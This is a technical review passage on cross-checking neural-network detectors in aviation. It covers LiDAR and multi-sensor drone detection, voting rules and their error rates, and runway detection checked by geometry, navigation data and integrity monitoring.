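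A second test at a lock in Hamburg lasted 43 seconds, or 430 frames. The team had trained the network on data from the same lock and added a tracker to follow drones the network missed. The system followed both survey drones in 342 frames, one in 83 and neither in five. Manduhu and colleagues report no false-detection rate for this test. They found that the drones often appeared at the edge of the scanned area, where the LiDAR records fewer points, and moving ships and reflections from water and structures also caused difficulties.

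The system is light enough to fly on a DJI M300, which can carry 2.7 kilograms and supply 96 watts to its payload. The on-board computer processes a frame in 41 to 66 milliseconds, depending on the numerical precision. The maximum detection range is about 68 metres, which two drones approaching each other at a combined 30 metres a second would cover in 2.3 seconds. The camera-based method of James and colleagues detected a light aircraft at a mean distance of 2,445 metres. A light aircraft is a much larger target than a drone, but the difference in range is so great that a LiDAR unit of this kind could not confirm most of the camera's detections until very late.

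### A different sensor with a similar algorithm

Manduhu and colleagues' detector uses LiDAR instead of a camera, but its algorithm is much like a camera-based detector's. It turns the point cloud into an image and searches it with a convolutional network trained on labelled examples. Tracing the detector's behaviour to requirements is no easier than it is for a camera network.

Pairing a LiDAR network with a camera network would protect against glare and droplets on the camera's lens, but both networks could learn the same errors in training. If a team trained both on the same flights of one quadrotor model, both might fail to recognise a balloon or a fixed-wing drone. Labelling errors could also affect both. Manduhu and colleagues calculated the bounding boxes used as labels from the drones' recorded flight positions, so an error in those records could shift the labels for both sensors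 in the same way.

Like a blob detector, a classical LiDAR algorithm avoids these shared errors. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) proposes using one to check an air taxi's neural detectors during landing. The algorithm compares the slopes between neighbouring LiDAR points. On flat ground the slope stays nearly constant, so a sudden change indicates an obstacle.

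The software then compares these obstacles with the neural network's detections. If the network has missed an obstacle that poses a collision risk, the air taxi stops and hovers. This check catches obstacles the network misses but does not remove its false detections. Bansal and colleagues tested the braking logic in simulation without a neural network, treating every obstacle as one the network had missed. The air taxi avoided all the obstacles, but the test does not show how often a network and the LiDAR algorithm would both miss the same one.

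### Thin objects, dark surfaces and weather

Bansal and colleagues calculate the smallest obstacle that their algorithm will always detect:

minimum size = 2 × largest angle between neighbouring beams, in radians × distance

The factor of two ensures that at least two neighbouring beams hit the obstacle. The LiDAR unit in the earlier example, whose largest angle is 0.2 degrees, is guaranteed to detect a drone 0.3 metres high only up to 43 metres away, although it will often detect one farther out. It is guaranteed to detect a wire one centimetre thick only within 1.4 metres, which is far too close to avoid a collision.

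The angle between beams also limits how fast an aircraft can safely fly. The simulated LiDAR unit in Bansal and colleagues' study has beams one degree apart, so it is certain to detect a half-metre-wide obstacle only within 14 metres. With the study's worst-case braking of 1.34 metres per second squared, the air taxi must descend at 6.2 metres per second or less to stop in that distance, even with no processing delay.

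The guarantee also assumes that every solid surface within range returns an echo. Bansal and colleagues exclude extremely absorbent or transparent surfaces, such as very dark paint or clear glass. For a surface that fills the whole beam, the maximum range is proportional to the square root of the share of light it reflects. If a unit can detect a pale wall that reflects 80% of the light from up to 200 metres away, it can detect a dark wall that reflects 10% from up to 71 metres away. A camera can help here, since a black drone that returns weak echoes may stand out clearly against a bright sky.

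Fog affects both the camera and the LiDAR unit, but it weakens the laser signal twice, on the way out and on the way back. In meteorology, a visibility of 200 metres means that fog reduces a beam to 5% of its strength over that distance. For a drone 68 metres away in such fog, 13% of the laser signal would survive the round trip, and the camera image would keep about 36% of the drone's contrast. The LiDAR unit could therefore lose the drone while the camera still detects it, and a cross-check that requires both sensors to detect the drone would reject a correct detection.

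Rain can weaken LiDAR echoes, and drops close to the sensor can produce false ones. Two Amazon MK30 delivery drones crashed in Oregon in December 2024 after false LiDAR readings led to their propellers shutting down in flight. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed faulty readings made worse by rain and a software change that made the sensors more sensitive.

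The previous model, the MK27, had two mechanical switches that the ground pushed in on landing. According to an unnamed source in Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), the MK27 confirmed a landing only when two of its three sensors agreed, so a false LiDAR reading alone would not have confirmed one. Amazon called the reporting on the switches misleading and said it had since added other sensor inputs to prevent false readings.

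Reflections can make both a camera and a LiDAR unit detect a drone that is not there. If still water or glass reflects a drone, the camera image shows a second drone. A laser beam can also bounce off the surface, hit the real drone and return by the same path. The LiDAR unit then places a drone behind the surface, at a distance consistent with the size of the camera's box, so the size check would accept the reflection.

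*When Weak Reports Matter* (2026) found a similar problem with radio receivers, where one reflecting surface caused several receivers to report the same false drone position. Its method correctly located 24 of 40 drones and produced 25 outputs that matched no drone. With the drones' reflections removed from the data, it located 32 and produced no false outputs.

### Combining a network, a blob detector and LiDAR

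A designer could combine a neural network and a blob detector on the camera images with geometric clustering on the LiDAR points. As of October 2026, no published flight test appears to have measured how often these three methods make the same errors, so the performance of the combination is unknown.

A simple two-of-three vote would be a poor choice because two of the votes depend on the same camera. Suppose each source makes a false detection in 0.1% of frames, at ten frames a second, and half of the network's false detections come from insects or cloud that also trigger the blob detector. The two camera-based detectors would then wrongly outvote the LiDAR unit about 18 times an hour. Requiring a detection from LiDAR and at least one camera-based detector would reduce this to about one false detection every 19 hours, if the LiDAR errors are independent of the camera-based ones.

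The stricter rule, which requires a LiDAR detection, misses more real drones. If each camera-based detector finds 95% of drones per frame, LiDAR finds 80%, and their misses are independent, the two-of-three vote finds 98% and the stricter rule finds 80%. Beyond the LiDAR unit's range, the stricter rule finds none.

For this reason, the response should depend on which sources agree. The table shows one possible design for objects within LiDAR range.

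| Network | Blob detector | LiDAR | Possible cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Drone, or its reflection | Avoid |
| Yes | No | Yes | Drone against a cluttered background | Avoid |
| No | Yes | Yes | Unfamiliar object, such as a balloon | Avoid |
| No | No | Yes | Overexposed image, crane arm or rain | Slow down and scan again |
| Yes | Yes | No | Insect or cloud, or a very dark drone | Slow down and scan again |
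| Yes | No | No | Error by the network | Wait for more frames |
| No | Yes | No | Image noise or a scrap of cloud | Wait for more frames |

The LiDAR counts as detecting an object when it finds a group of points of plausible size in the right place. Beyond its range, the system has only the two camera-based detectors. If they agree, it could change course gently, which would do little harm if both were wrong.

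To measure the joint errors, a team could fly a target drone with centimetre-accurate satellite positioning, as Khosravi and colleagues did, and record the output of all three detectors in every frame. The team would then count how often each combination in the table occurs with and without a drone present, and how often all three detectors miss the drone. The flights would have to include low sun, fog, rain and still water, and targets that were not in the network's training data.

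## Drone surveillance that requires two sensors to agree

A drone detector on the ground looks for the same small flying objects as one on an aircraft, but weight and power limit its choice of sensors much less. *Real-Time Drone Detection and Tracking With Visible, Thermal and Acoustic Sensors* (Svanström, Englund and Alonso-Fernandez, 2020) describes a system that combines a visible-light camera, a thermal camera and a microphone. The system reports an object only when a chosen number of these sensors detect something. The same researchers give a fuller account in *Drone Detection and Tracking in Real-Time by Fusion of Different Sensing Modalities* (2022).

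### A detector for each sensor

The two cameras sit side by side on a motorised platform mounted on a surveyor's tripod, and each has a field of view about 24 degrees wide. Each camera has its own YOLOv2 network, which classifies objects as drones, birds, aeroplanes or helicopters. Svanström and colleagues included the other three classes because they are easy to mistake for drones. They trained each network on 120 ten-second clips and tested it on 60 others.

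The table shows the test results for drones, grouped by the drone's width in the thermal image. The last column is the product of the two recalls, which is the share of drones that both cameras would detect if their misses were independent.

| Width of drone (pixels) | Thermal precision / recall | Visible precision / recall | Detected by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 15 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.83 / 0.95 | 0.84 |
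| 5 to 15 | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.77 / 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Less than 5 | 0.83 / 0.48 | 0.84 / 0.55 | 0.27 |

A drone 0.3 metres across is 15 pixels wide at about 15 metres and 5 pixels wide at about 46 metres. Beyond that distance, a rule that requires both cameras to agree would miss most drones in any single frame.

A third network classifies one-second audio clips as a drone, a helicopter or background noise. In tests it had 97% precision and 96% recall for drones, but outdoors it works only up to 35–45 metres. It also doesn't locate the sound, so the system cannot check whether the sound comes from the object in the image.

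The system also has a fish-eye camera with a 180-degree view. It finds moving objects by background subtraction and blob detection, and the platform then turns the main cameras towards them. A radio receiver picks up the positions that many aircraft broadcast (ADS-B). The team tried a small radar but left it out because it usually detected a drone only within 18 metres.

### Sensor weights and the minimum number of sensors

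Ten times a second, the software collects the latest label and confidence score from each sensor. It multiplies each score by a weight the operator chose for that sensor, then adds up the weighted scores for each class across all sensors and the last ten rounds. The system outputs the class with the highest total.

Suppose the thermal network reports an aeroplane at a confidence of 0.6 throughout that second, and the sound network reports a drone at 0.9. With both weights at 1.0, the totals are 6 for an aeroplane and 9 for a drone, so the output is "drone". If the operator halves the microphone's weight, the drone's total falls to 4.5 and the output changes to "aeroplane".

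A separate setting determines how many sensors must detect an object before the system gives any output. When it is set to two and both cameras and the microphone are on, the rule resembles a two-of-three vote. However, the software doesn't check that the sensors report the same class or position, so the association gate is effectively the cameras' whole view. An insect in one corner of the visible image and a cloud in the opposite corner of the thermal image would count as agreement.

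A three-second recording shows the effect of this loose rule. The thermal network labelled a drone first as an aeroplane, then correctly, and later as a helicopter and a bird. For the first few frames in which the system gave an output, the visible camera had not yet detected anything, so the thermal network's "aeroplane" satisfied the two-sensor minimum and the sound network supplied the correct label. In another recording, the sound network gave a wrong label with high confidence, and the system's output was wrong too.

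### Results with a drone in view

Svanström and colleagues identified 73 detection opportunities, which they define as periods when a drone stayed in view of both cameras. These lasted from a fraction of a second to 28 seconds. With all weights at 1.0 and a minimum of two sensors, the system output "drone" at some point in 78% of them, or about 57. The visible camera, the best single sensor, did so in 67%, or about 49.

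This measure is generous because one correct output in 28 seconds counts as a success. The sample is also small, so even if the 73 opportunities were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 78% would run from about 67% to 86%. An improvement is still plausible, because a two-of-three vote can detect more objects than any one of its sensors, and here the sensors did not have to agree on the label.

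The visible camera's most frequent problem was its autofocus. A clear sky gives the lens nothing to focus on, so a drone may be too blurred to detect. The thermal camera does not have this problem, and in one recording it was the only camera to detect the drone. Under the two-sensor rule, the system could report such a drone only if it was close enough for the microphone to detect. The recalls in the table exclude most of these failures, because the team tested the networks only on clips in which people could see the object clearly enough to label it.

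### Insects and clouds

To study false detections, the team reviewed ten minutes of video without a drone, frame by frame. The cameras made 31 false detections.

| Cause | Thermal camera | Visible camera |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 20 | 1 |
| Insect | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 28 | 3 |

Requiring at least two sensors to agree would have kept all 31 out of the system's output. But the networks had labelled only three of them as drones, all clouds in the thermal image. They had labelled 18 as birds, nine as aeroplanes and one as a helicopter. If the operator wanted alarms only for drones, the rule would have prevented three false alarms in ten minutes.

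These causes rarely affect two sensors at once. An insect a few centimetres from one lens may be outside the other camera's view and is gone almost immediately. Clouds, especially small ones and the sunlit edges of large ones, can mislead the thermal network for several seconds, probably because they look like warm spots against a cold sky. The same cloud is easier to recognise in the visible camera's image, which has colour and more detail. Neither insects nor clouds sound like a drone from a distance, and an autofocus failure affects only one camera.

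Real objects are more likely to mislead several sensors at once. A bird appears in both images, and the two networks have the same basic design and were trained on the same kinds of targets at the same airports. If one mistakes a distant bird for a drone, the other may too. The list of false detections contains no such case, so it is little evidence of how well the rule works for birds. In the radio-receiver study *When Weak Reports Matter*, several receivers falsely confirmed other moving objects as drones in 12 of 48 cases.

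### How little ten minutes can prove

Ten minutes without a joint false detection shows only that the rate is below 18 an hour, with 95% confidence by the 3/*n* rule. Showing that the rate is below 0.001 an hour would take 3,000 hours without one, spread over different seasons and weather.

The two cameras could even have made joint errors fairly often without any appearing in the sample. Suppose that their errors are independent and that each lasts one second. A visible-camera error then overlaps with any thermal error that starts up to a second before or after it. The expected number of overlaps in 600 seconds is

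3 × 28 × 2 ÷ 600 = 0.28

Even at a rate of 1.7 joint false detections an hour, the chance of seeing none in the sample is about 76%. The sample nearly contained one. The visible camera falsely detected an insect at 9 minutes 29 seconds, and the thermal camera falsely detected a cloud one second later. If the two errors had overlapped, the system would have counted them as agreement.

The published list covers only the cameras, so it does not show how often the microphone was wrong at the site. In the sound test, the network classified about 13 of 99 background samples as a drone or a helicopter. At that rate, the microphone would have confirmed about four of the cameras' 31 false detections by chance. Since it confirmed none, it was probably more accurate at the site than in the test. Svanström and colleagues see a need for better ways to evaluate whole systems.

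### A radar that directs a camera

CS Group, a French technology company, and the research institutes IRT Saint-Exupéry and ONERA are developing a surveillance system that uses its sensors in sequence. Belcaid and colleagues describe a radar that scans a sector 120 degrees wide out to 5 kilometres and classifies objects as drones, birds or other. The radar classifies small objects poorly, partly because birds and small drones return similar echoes. A camera therefore examines each location the radar reports, and a neural network confirms what the object is.

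The system must detect drones at least half a metre across at distances of up to 800 metres. Belcaid and colleagues divide this space into three areas, of which A3 is the farthest. The exact requirements are confidential, but the published ones limit both false alarms and missed drones to 20% and allow 50 milliseconds for each detection. The researchers do not specify whether the false-alarm limit is a share of all alarms or of all harmless objects.

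| | Areas A1 and A2 | Area A3 |
|---|---|---|
| Required classification accuracy | At least 90% | At least 80% |
| Tiles per image | Three, each 1,080 × 1,080 pixels | Eight, each 640 × 640 pixels |
| Overlap between tiles | 50% | 30% |
| Reduction in size | To 640 × 640 pixels | None |

The network takes images 640 pixels square, but the camera produces images of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels. Shrinking the whole image would erase much of a distant drone, so the software cuts the image into tiles. For the nearer areas, it uses large tiles and shrinks them, because a close drone remains big enough to recognise. A drone 40 pixels wide would still be about 24 pixels wide after shrinking. For A3, the software leaves the tiles at full resolution. The tiles overlap because networks often miss objects near the edge of an image, and a drone cut off by one tile's edge should be complete in the next.

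After several optimisations, the network needs 15 milliseconds per tile, so three tiles take 45 milliseconds and eight take 120 if the computer processes them one after another. Belcaid and colleagues report that the system still meets its time limit, even though processing the tiles in batches saved no time, so the limit may apply to each tile. The delay would matter little for a distant drone, which travels less than two metres in 120 milliseconds at 15 metres a second.

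### Evidence for the draft ED-324

Much of the work went into preparing evidence for ED-324, the European designation of ARP6983, which was still a draft at the time. Belcaid and colleagues derived the ODD from realistic scenarios, such as a drone approaching over a town on a clear winter afternoon. The ODD covers drones with two or four rotors, between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., in sunny or slightly cloudy weather. They then translated these conditions into measurable image properties, including brightness, background detail, and the size and position of objects.

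This translation lets a developer compare a dataset with the ODD. The team's original images had a suitable range of object sizes. The team more than tripled the dataset by moving drones away from the centre of the image and adding more varied backgrounds and brightness. Much of the added variety came from editing existing images, so it may not represent new weather or new types of drone as well as fresh recordings would.

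The team also wanted to trace the running program back to the trained model. They ran the network with open-source software and replaced a closed Nvidia library with their own code for matrix multiplication, the network's main calculation. Their version is slower but fast enough. The tracing still stops at Nvidia's drivers and hardware.

The ODD treats distant aeroplanes and helicopters as rare exceptions, and the operator can keep them rare by not installing the system near an airport. This restriction makes the network easier to approve but rules out some of the places that most need protection from drones. Svanström and colleagues instead trained their networks to recognise aeroplanes and helicopters, and added the ADS-B receiver to help identify them.

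The study covers only the camera function. It gives no detection rates for the radar or the combined system, and no measured precision or recall for the camera network. Belcaid and colleagues leave an independent monitor without machine learning for future work, and expect building one to be difficult because the task depends heavily on images.

### Parallel voting and cue-then-confirm

Svanström and colleagues' cameras and microphone run in parallel, so any of them can detect a drone first. In a cue-then-confirm arrangement, such as the French system, one sensor searches and another examines only what the first finds. Anything the first sensor misses therefore goes undetected, as with a blob detector used as a trigger.

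Suppose the radar detects 90% of drones and the camera recognises 80% of the drones it examines. A cue-then-confirm system then confirms 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of drones. Two sensors in parallel with the same rates would also agree on 72% if their misses were independent. However, the parallel camera would detect another 8% that the radar missed, and the system could respond to those with a warning or a closer look. With cue-then-confirm, the 10% of drones that the radar misses produce no response.

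In return, the second sensor can cover a small part of the sky in more detail, for example through a long lens. In outdoor tests reported in *Early versus Late RGB–Infrared Fusion for Counter-UAV Detection* (De Zan, Tavaris and colleagues, 2026), detection was sometimes intermittent without zoom but reliable at two and four times magnification. Svanström and colleagues used ADS-B data to point a visible camera at an airliner more than 35 kilometres away, and their system recognised it even though it was only about 1.4 pixels wide in the image.

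A single camera with a narrow field of view can examine only one direction at a time. If the radar reports 20 objects and the camera needs two seconds for each, the last one waits almost 40 seconds. A drone flying at 15 metres a second covers more than 500 metres in that time. The radar's false targets also tend to be difficult for the camera. Many are birds, which a camera network is more likely to mistake for drones than it is random patches of sky. Testers therefore have to measure the camera's false detections on objects the radar has reported.

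A system can combine both arrangements. Svanström and colleagues' fish-eye camera detects drones only up to about 50 metres, because its noise filter removes smaller objects. When the fish-eye camera finds nothing, the platform sweeps the sky in a fixed pattern, and the main cameras can detect a drone without a cue.

### Measurements of paired sensors from 2026

Several 2026 studies compare visible and thermal cameras with a combination of the two. De Zan and colleagues replaced the blue channel of each visible image with the thermal image and ran one network on the result. *Alignment-Aware and Reliability-Gated Multimodal Fusion for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) merges the images with weights that depend on how well the images match locally. In *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026), Suttorp, Mohammadi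 Ziabari and Alsahag kept two separate networks and combined their outputs.

| Study and measure | Visible | Thermal | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Zan and colleagues, precision / recall | 97.9% / 91.7% | 89.0% / 80.8% | 95.9% / 94.6% |
| *Alignment-Aware and Reliability-Gated Multimodal Fusion for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Detection*, precision / recall | 94.1% / 91.9% | 99.2% / 98.6% | 98.6% / 98.6% |
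| Suttorp and colleagues, accuracy score | 59.8% | 60.4% | 67.0% |

The benefit of combining the sensors varies between studies. In De Zan and colleagues' test, the combination had recall about three percentage points higher than the visible camera, but precision two points lower. Their validation set had only 100 image pairs, so a few drones could account for the difference. The image-merging study used 49,139 images from each sensor, and no aircraft appeared in both training and testing. Its combination was clearly better than the visible camera but no better than the thermal camera alone.

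De Zan and colleagues also tested separate networks with a rule that accepts a detection from either camera. The software merges two boxes if their centres are less than 50 pixels apart and otherwise keeps both. On 400 image pairs, this method had a recall of 77%, compared with 83% for the merged images. Accepting detections from either camera should not normally reduce recall, but merging the boxes can. The merged box takes the larger width and height of the two originals, and an oversized box can fail the test's overlap requirement even if both cameras have found the drone.

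Suttorp and colleagues treat a missed detection as a lack of information rather than evidence that no drone is there, so a miss by one camera doesn't cancel a detection by the other. In their data, the drone was visible only in the thermal image in 4.6% of frames and only in the ordinary image in 0.26%. A rule that required both cameras to detect the drone would therefore miss it in almost 5% of frames, even if the networks detected every visible drone.

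The drone was missing from about 6% of the visible frames and 1% of the thermal ones. If these absences were independent, the drone would be missing from both in 0.06% of frames. The actual figure was roughly 1%, probably because a drone that leaves one camera's view or flies behind a building often disappears from the other's too.

*Sensing in Low-altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) reports a mean average precision of 83.2% for a detector that combines radar and camera data, on real data collected from the ground. Two other radar-camera methods reached 76.3% and 75.0%, and detectors that used only images also scored lower than the combined detector. Mean average precision summarises precision and recall over all confidence thresholds, so it does not show how many false detections the radar removed.

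None of these results measures how often two sensors make the same false detection when no drone is present. Every image in the image-merging study contains a drone, and so do almost all the frames that Suttorp and colleagues used. *A2A-UAV* (2026), a dataset recorded from the air, could help to measure how often two sensors miss the same drone. It pairs visible, thermal and radio data on the same drones, and 105,263 of its samples also include radar. Only the visible and panoramic images have bounding boxes so far, so researchers would have to label the drones in the thermal and radar data. To measure shared false detections, they would also need many hours of recordings without drones, including birds, insects and sunlit clouds.

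## Checking a runway detector against geometry, maps and other navigation sources

Confirming a drone detection takes another live sensor because a drone can appear anywhere in the sky, but runways are fixed, and aviation databases list their positions and dimensions. A landing aircraft can therefore check its runway detections against stored data, the laws of perspective and its other navigation equipment.

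### From a camera image to a position

A vision-based landing system uses camera images of the runway to calculate where the aircraft is. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, describe one for an autonomous cargo aircraft. It has three main steps:

1. A neural network finds the runway in the image and gives the pixel positions of its four corners.
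2. A pose estimator calculates the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation) from those corners.
3. A tracker follows the corners from one image to the next with conventional image processing and smooths the result.

The pose estimator gets the corners' true positions on the ground from a database. It starts with a rough pose, calculates where the corners would appear in an image taken from that pose, and measures how far these points are from the corners the network found. It then adjusts the pose to minimize the sum of the squared distances.

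Small pixel errors can cause large position errors. A runway 45 metres wide might appear 20 pixels wide from 3 kilometres away. If the network places each side one pixel too far in, the runway appears 18 pixels wide and the estimated distance becomes 3,333 metres. If the network instead shifts the whole runway two pixels sideways, the estimated sideways position changes by only 4.5 metres, as long as another instrument supplies the aircraft's heading. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) warn that errors of more than two pixels can put the estimated position off by hundreds of metres, mainly along the direction of flight.

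The Swiss company Daedalean has tested such a system in flight with the FAA. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes how one network finds the runway in the full image and a second extracts its geometry from an enlarged section. Conventional software then calculates how far the aircraft is from the correct descent path. The system made 18 approaches on two flights in Florida in March 2021. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that it performed well and that they understood its failures. A company statement published by AVweb (2022) adds that it recognised runways absent from its training data. Even if all 18 approaches had been perfect, they would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 15%.

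### How the critical error changes during a landing

In the 2020 study *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues from the Swedish aerospace company Saab and Mälardalen University point out that the most dangerous kind of error changes as the aircraft descends.

Far from the runway, a false detection matters much more than missing the runway in a few images. If the network mistakes a motorway for the runway, the system may guide the aircraft towards the motorway. If it misses the runway in a few images, it can still find it in later ones. At 70 metres a second, the last 3 kilometres take 43 seconds, and a camera taking ten images a second gives the network about 430 chances to detect the runway in that time. If it never does, the aircraft can abandon the landing and climb away, which is called a go-around.

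Close to touchdown, the aircraft is already lined up, and the main danger is that the network misses an obstacle on the runway. The obstacle's class hardly matters, because the aircraft has to avoid it whether it is a fire engine or a car.

The best rule for combining two sources therefore changes too. Requiring both sources to agree works better for finding the runway, while accepting a detection from either works better for finding obstacles. On approach, the sources should also agree on the object's class, but near touchdown it is enough for their positions to match.

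Accepting an obstacle report from either source alone leads to more unnecessary go-arounds. An aircraft flying at 60 metres a second on a three-degree descent takes about ten seconds to descend the last 100 feet (30 metres). If each source reported a false obstacle once every 1,000 seconds, about one landing in 50 would end in an unnecessary go-around during those ten seconds, when there is the least room for error in the manoeuvre.

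Forsberg and colleagues suggest training one network for each task and loading the second as the aircraft nears the runway. Switching networks would need a safeguard, since a wrong height reading could trigger the switch too early. Geometry and maps help only with finding the runway, because no database contains the position of a vehicle that should not be on it.

### Layers of checks around one network

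Durand and colleagues, from the autonomous-flight company Xwing and Stanford University, treat the network as a black box. They add checks that limit the harm it can do, then estimate how often it fails. The checks include comparisons with the instrument landing system (ILS), whose radio beams mark the correct path to the runway, and with a combination of GPS and inertial navigation. An inertial system updates the aircraft's last known position using measurements of acceleration and rotation.

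| Check | What the system compares | An error that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The network's score with a minimum of 0.7 | A road that the network confidently calls a runway |
| Geometry | The four corners with the shape of a runway | Another strip with the same proportions |
| Continuity | The new position with the previous one | An error present from the first image |
| Identity | The detected runway with the expected one | A runway that has changed since the last map update |
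| Navigation | The position with ILS or GPS and inertial estimates | An error smaller than the permitted difference |

Only the navigation check uses other sensors. It can be stricter about sideways position than about distance. At 3 kilometres, the vision system's distance estimate may be wrong by hundreds of metres, so the check has to permit differences that large, but sideways errors are much smaller. If the detector mistook a road 200 metres to one side for the runway, the check would catch the error, but it might miss a 200-metre error in distance. Durand and colleagues do not specify the permitted differences or test how many faulty outputs the checks stop.

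They also train the network on every runway where the company expects to land, including alternates, to reduce the risk of errors. They call this "healthy" overfitting. The company's airline served 65 airports. The approach is sensible for a fixed route network, but the results give little evidence of how the detector would perform on unfamiliar runways. The final test set had 3,488 real images from only nine flights.

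### A failure probability from 33 samples

In an illustrative safety assessment, Durand and colleagues classify failure to detect the runway as major. They assign the detector DAL C and a limit of 10⁻⁴ failures per approach. Demonstrating this directly would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure, so they use a method called Bayesian safety validation, which needs far fewer tests:

1. Engineers describe the operating conditions with a few numbers and estimate how often each combination occurs. The example uses the distance to the runway, up to 4 nautical miles (7.4 kilometres), and the angle of descent.
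2. The software runs the detector on a simulated image for one combination and records whether it fails.
3. It fits a statistical model that predicts the probability of failure for untested combinations, and uses the model to choose the next test.
4. It averages the predictions, giving more weight to common conditions.

After 33 tests, the estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³, or 58 times the limit. Durand and colleagues stopped the process early to show what a developer could do about a failed requirement. The developer could, for example, improve the network or use it only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where the researchers say it could meet the limit.

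The estimate depends on realistic simulated images, correct assumptions about how common each condition is, and failures that cluster in regions the model can learn. If the detector failed in one in 10,000 conditions, scattered at random, 33 tests would have only a 0.3% chance of finding any failures. The analysis covers distance and angle but not fog, low sun or snow, although Durand and colleagues say that a full one would include more conditions.

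The calculation also treats each combination of distance and angle as a separate case, although a real approach passes through many distances. Under the distribution in the example, a detector that always failed beyond 3.7 nautical miles and never failed closer in would have a failure probability of about 5.8 × 10⁻³, but it would fail at the start of every approach from 4 nautical miles. Whether that matters depends on when the aircraft needs to detect the runway, which the requirement has to specify.

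The limit also applies only to missed runways. The same assessment classifies a wrong aircraft position as hazardous, with a limit of 10⁻⁷ per approach. A road mistaken for a runway could cause a wrong position if the false detection passed all the checks.

### Testing whether the corners fit a runway

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz et al., 2025) turns the geometric check into a statistical test. Its network estimates each runway corner's position and how far off that estimate might be.

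The network locates a corner by dividing the image into coarse cells and giving each cell a weight. The weights add up to one, and the corner's estimated position is the weighted average of the cells' positions. If one cell has a weight of 0.75 and its neighbour 0.25, the estimate is a quarter of the way from the first to the second, so its resolution can be much finer than the cell size.

For each coordinate, the network also predicts a standard deviation σ, the typical size of its error in pixels. In training, it learns σ from a penalty whose usual form for one coordinate is

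error² ÷ (2σ²) + ln σ

If the error is 1 pixel, the penalty is 0.5 for a predicted σ of 1, 1.31 for an overconfident σ of 0.5, and 1.15 for an overcautious σ of 3. The penalty is therefore lowest when the network's predicted uncertainty matches its actual errors.

Like a confidence score, σ can be misleading on an unfamiliar image, because the network may be badly wrong and still predict a small error. Valentin and colleagues therefore adapted a test called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which GPS receivers use to detect a faulty satellite signal by comparing it with the others.

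The four corners of a runway give eight measurements, one horizontal and one vertical for each corner. A pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation. The two extra measurements let the software check whether the corners are consistent with each other. It finds the best-fitting pose, calculates where the corners should appear from that pose, and divides each difference between the calculated and detected positions by its standard deviation, σ. It then adds up the squares of the results and rejects all four corners if the total is above a threshold.

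If the errors follow the predicted bell curves, the probability that the total for a good set of corners exceeds a threshold *t* is e^(−*t*/2). A threshold of 13.8 therefore rejects one good image in 1,000. The network was slightly overconfident, and Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing σ by about 20% for safety-critical use. Without this correction, the total would be 1.44 times as large as it should be, and the same threshold would reject about one good image in 120.

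### What the 2025 test measured

The data came from LARD, a public collection of runway images, with 10,093 images for training and 1,261 for validation. The table gives the average error in pixels for three networks, with a conventional output layer and with the weighted average.

| Network | Conventional output | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.46 | 0.80 |
| ResNet50 | 2.50 | 0.65 |
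| EfficientNet B5 | 10.59 | 0.50 |

All the networks processed 30 to 60 images a second on an ordinary laptop. The errors are measured in pixels on image sections 224 pixels square. If a runway was too large for a section, the software repeatedly scaled the image down by half until it fitted, so an error of one pixel could correspond to two or more in the original image.

Valentin and colleagues tested the monitor on a mistake that ResNet18 had made, in which it placed the far end of a runway 184 metres too close. They reproduced this error artificially for every validation image. The totals for faulty and normal cases were clearly separate, so a suitable threshold would catch this error reliably. However, they tested only one type and size of error, and an error of 20 metres would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary noise.

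The software also used the runway's known location to select each image section, so every section contained a complete runway. The test therefore did not check how the detector handles roads that look like runways. Valentin and colleagues call for further work on real images. *LARD 2.0* (2026) reports that most vision-based landing studies use private data or images from a single simulator, and that few describe their operating conditions in detail.

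### Errors that fit the geometry

The geometric test cannot detect an error that is consistent with another possible pose. If all four corners shift by the same amount, a slightly different position or heading would produce almost the same shift. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the test becomes weaker as the corners' errors become more correlated, and useless if they are perfectly correlated.

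The wrong runway can also pass a geometric check. A runway 22.5 metres wide and 1,000 metres long, seen from 1.5 kilometres away and 80 metres up, looks exactly the same as one twice as wide and long seen from twice the distance and height. If the system assumes it is seeing the larger runway, every corner fits, but it estimates its height as 160 metres instead of 80. A radio altimeter would reveal the error immediately.

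The test can miss a fault. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, calculate how large the resulting position error could be. Their protection level is a limit that the true error should exceed only with a very small, specified probability. If this limit is larger than the error the landing can tolerate, the system is treated as unavailable.

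The protection level for each direction has two parts:

protection level = largest position error from an undetected fault + margin for ordinary noise

For the first part, the software finds the fault that would move the position most while changing the test result least. In an invented example, such a fault could move the distance estimate by 320 metres without being reliably detected, and noise requires a margin of another 160 metres. The protection level is then 480 metres. If the landing can tolerate an error of only 300 metres, the aircraft has to use another source, even if the vision system is working perfectly.

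With four corners and an unknown pose, the method can cover a fault in only one corner, because the other three are just enough to determine the pose. The monitor detected the far-end error in the 2025 test, which misplaced two corners, but other two-corner errors would fit some possible pose and go undetected. If another instrument supplies the aircraft's orientation, only three unknowns remain and the method can cover faults in two corners. Using more points, such as runway markings, also helps.

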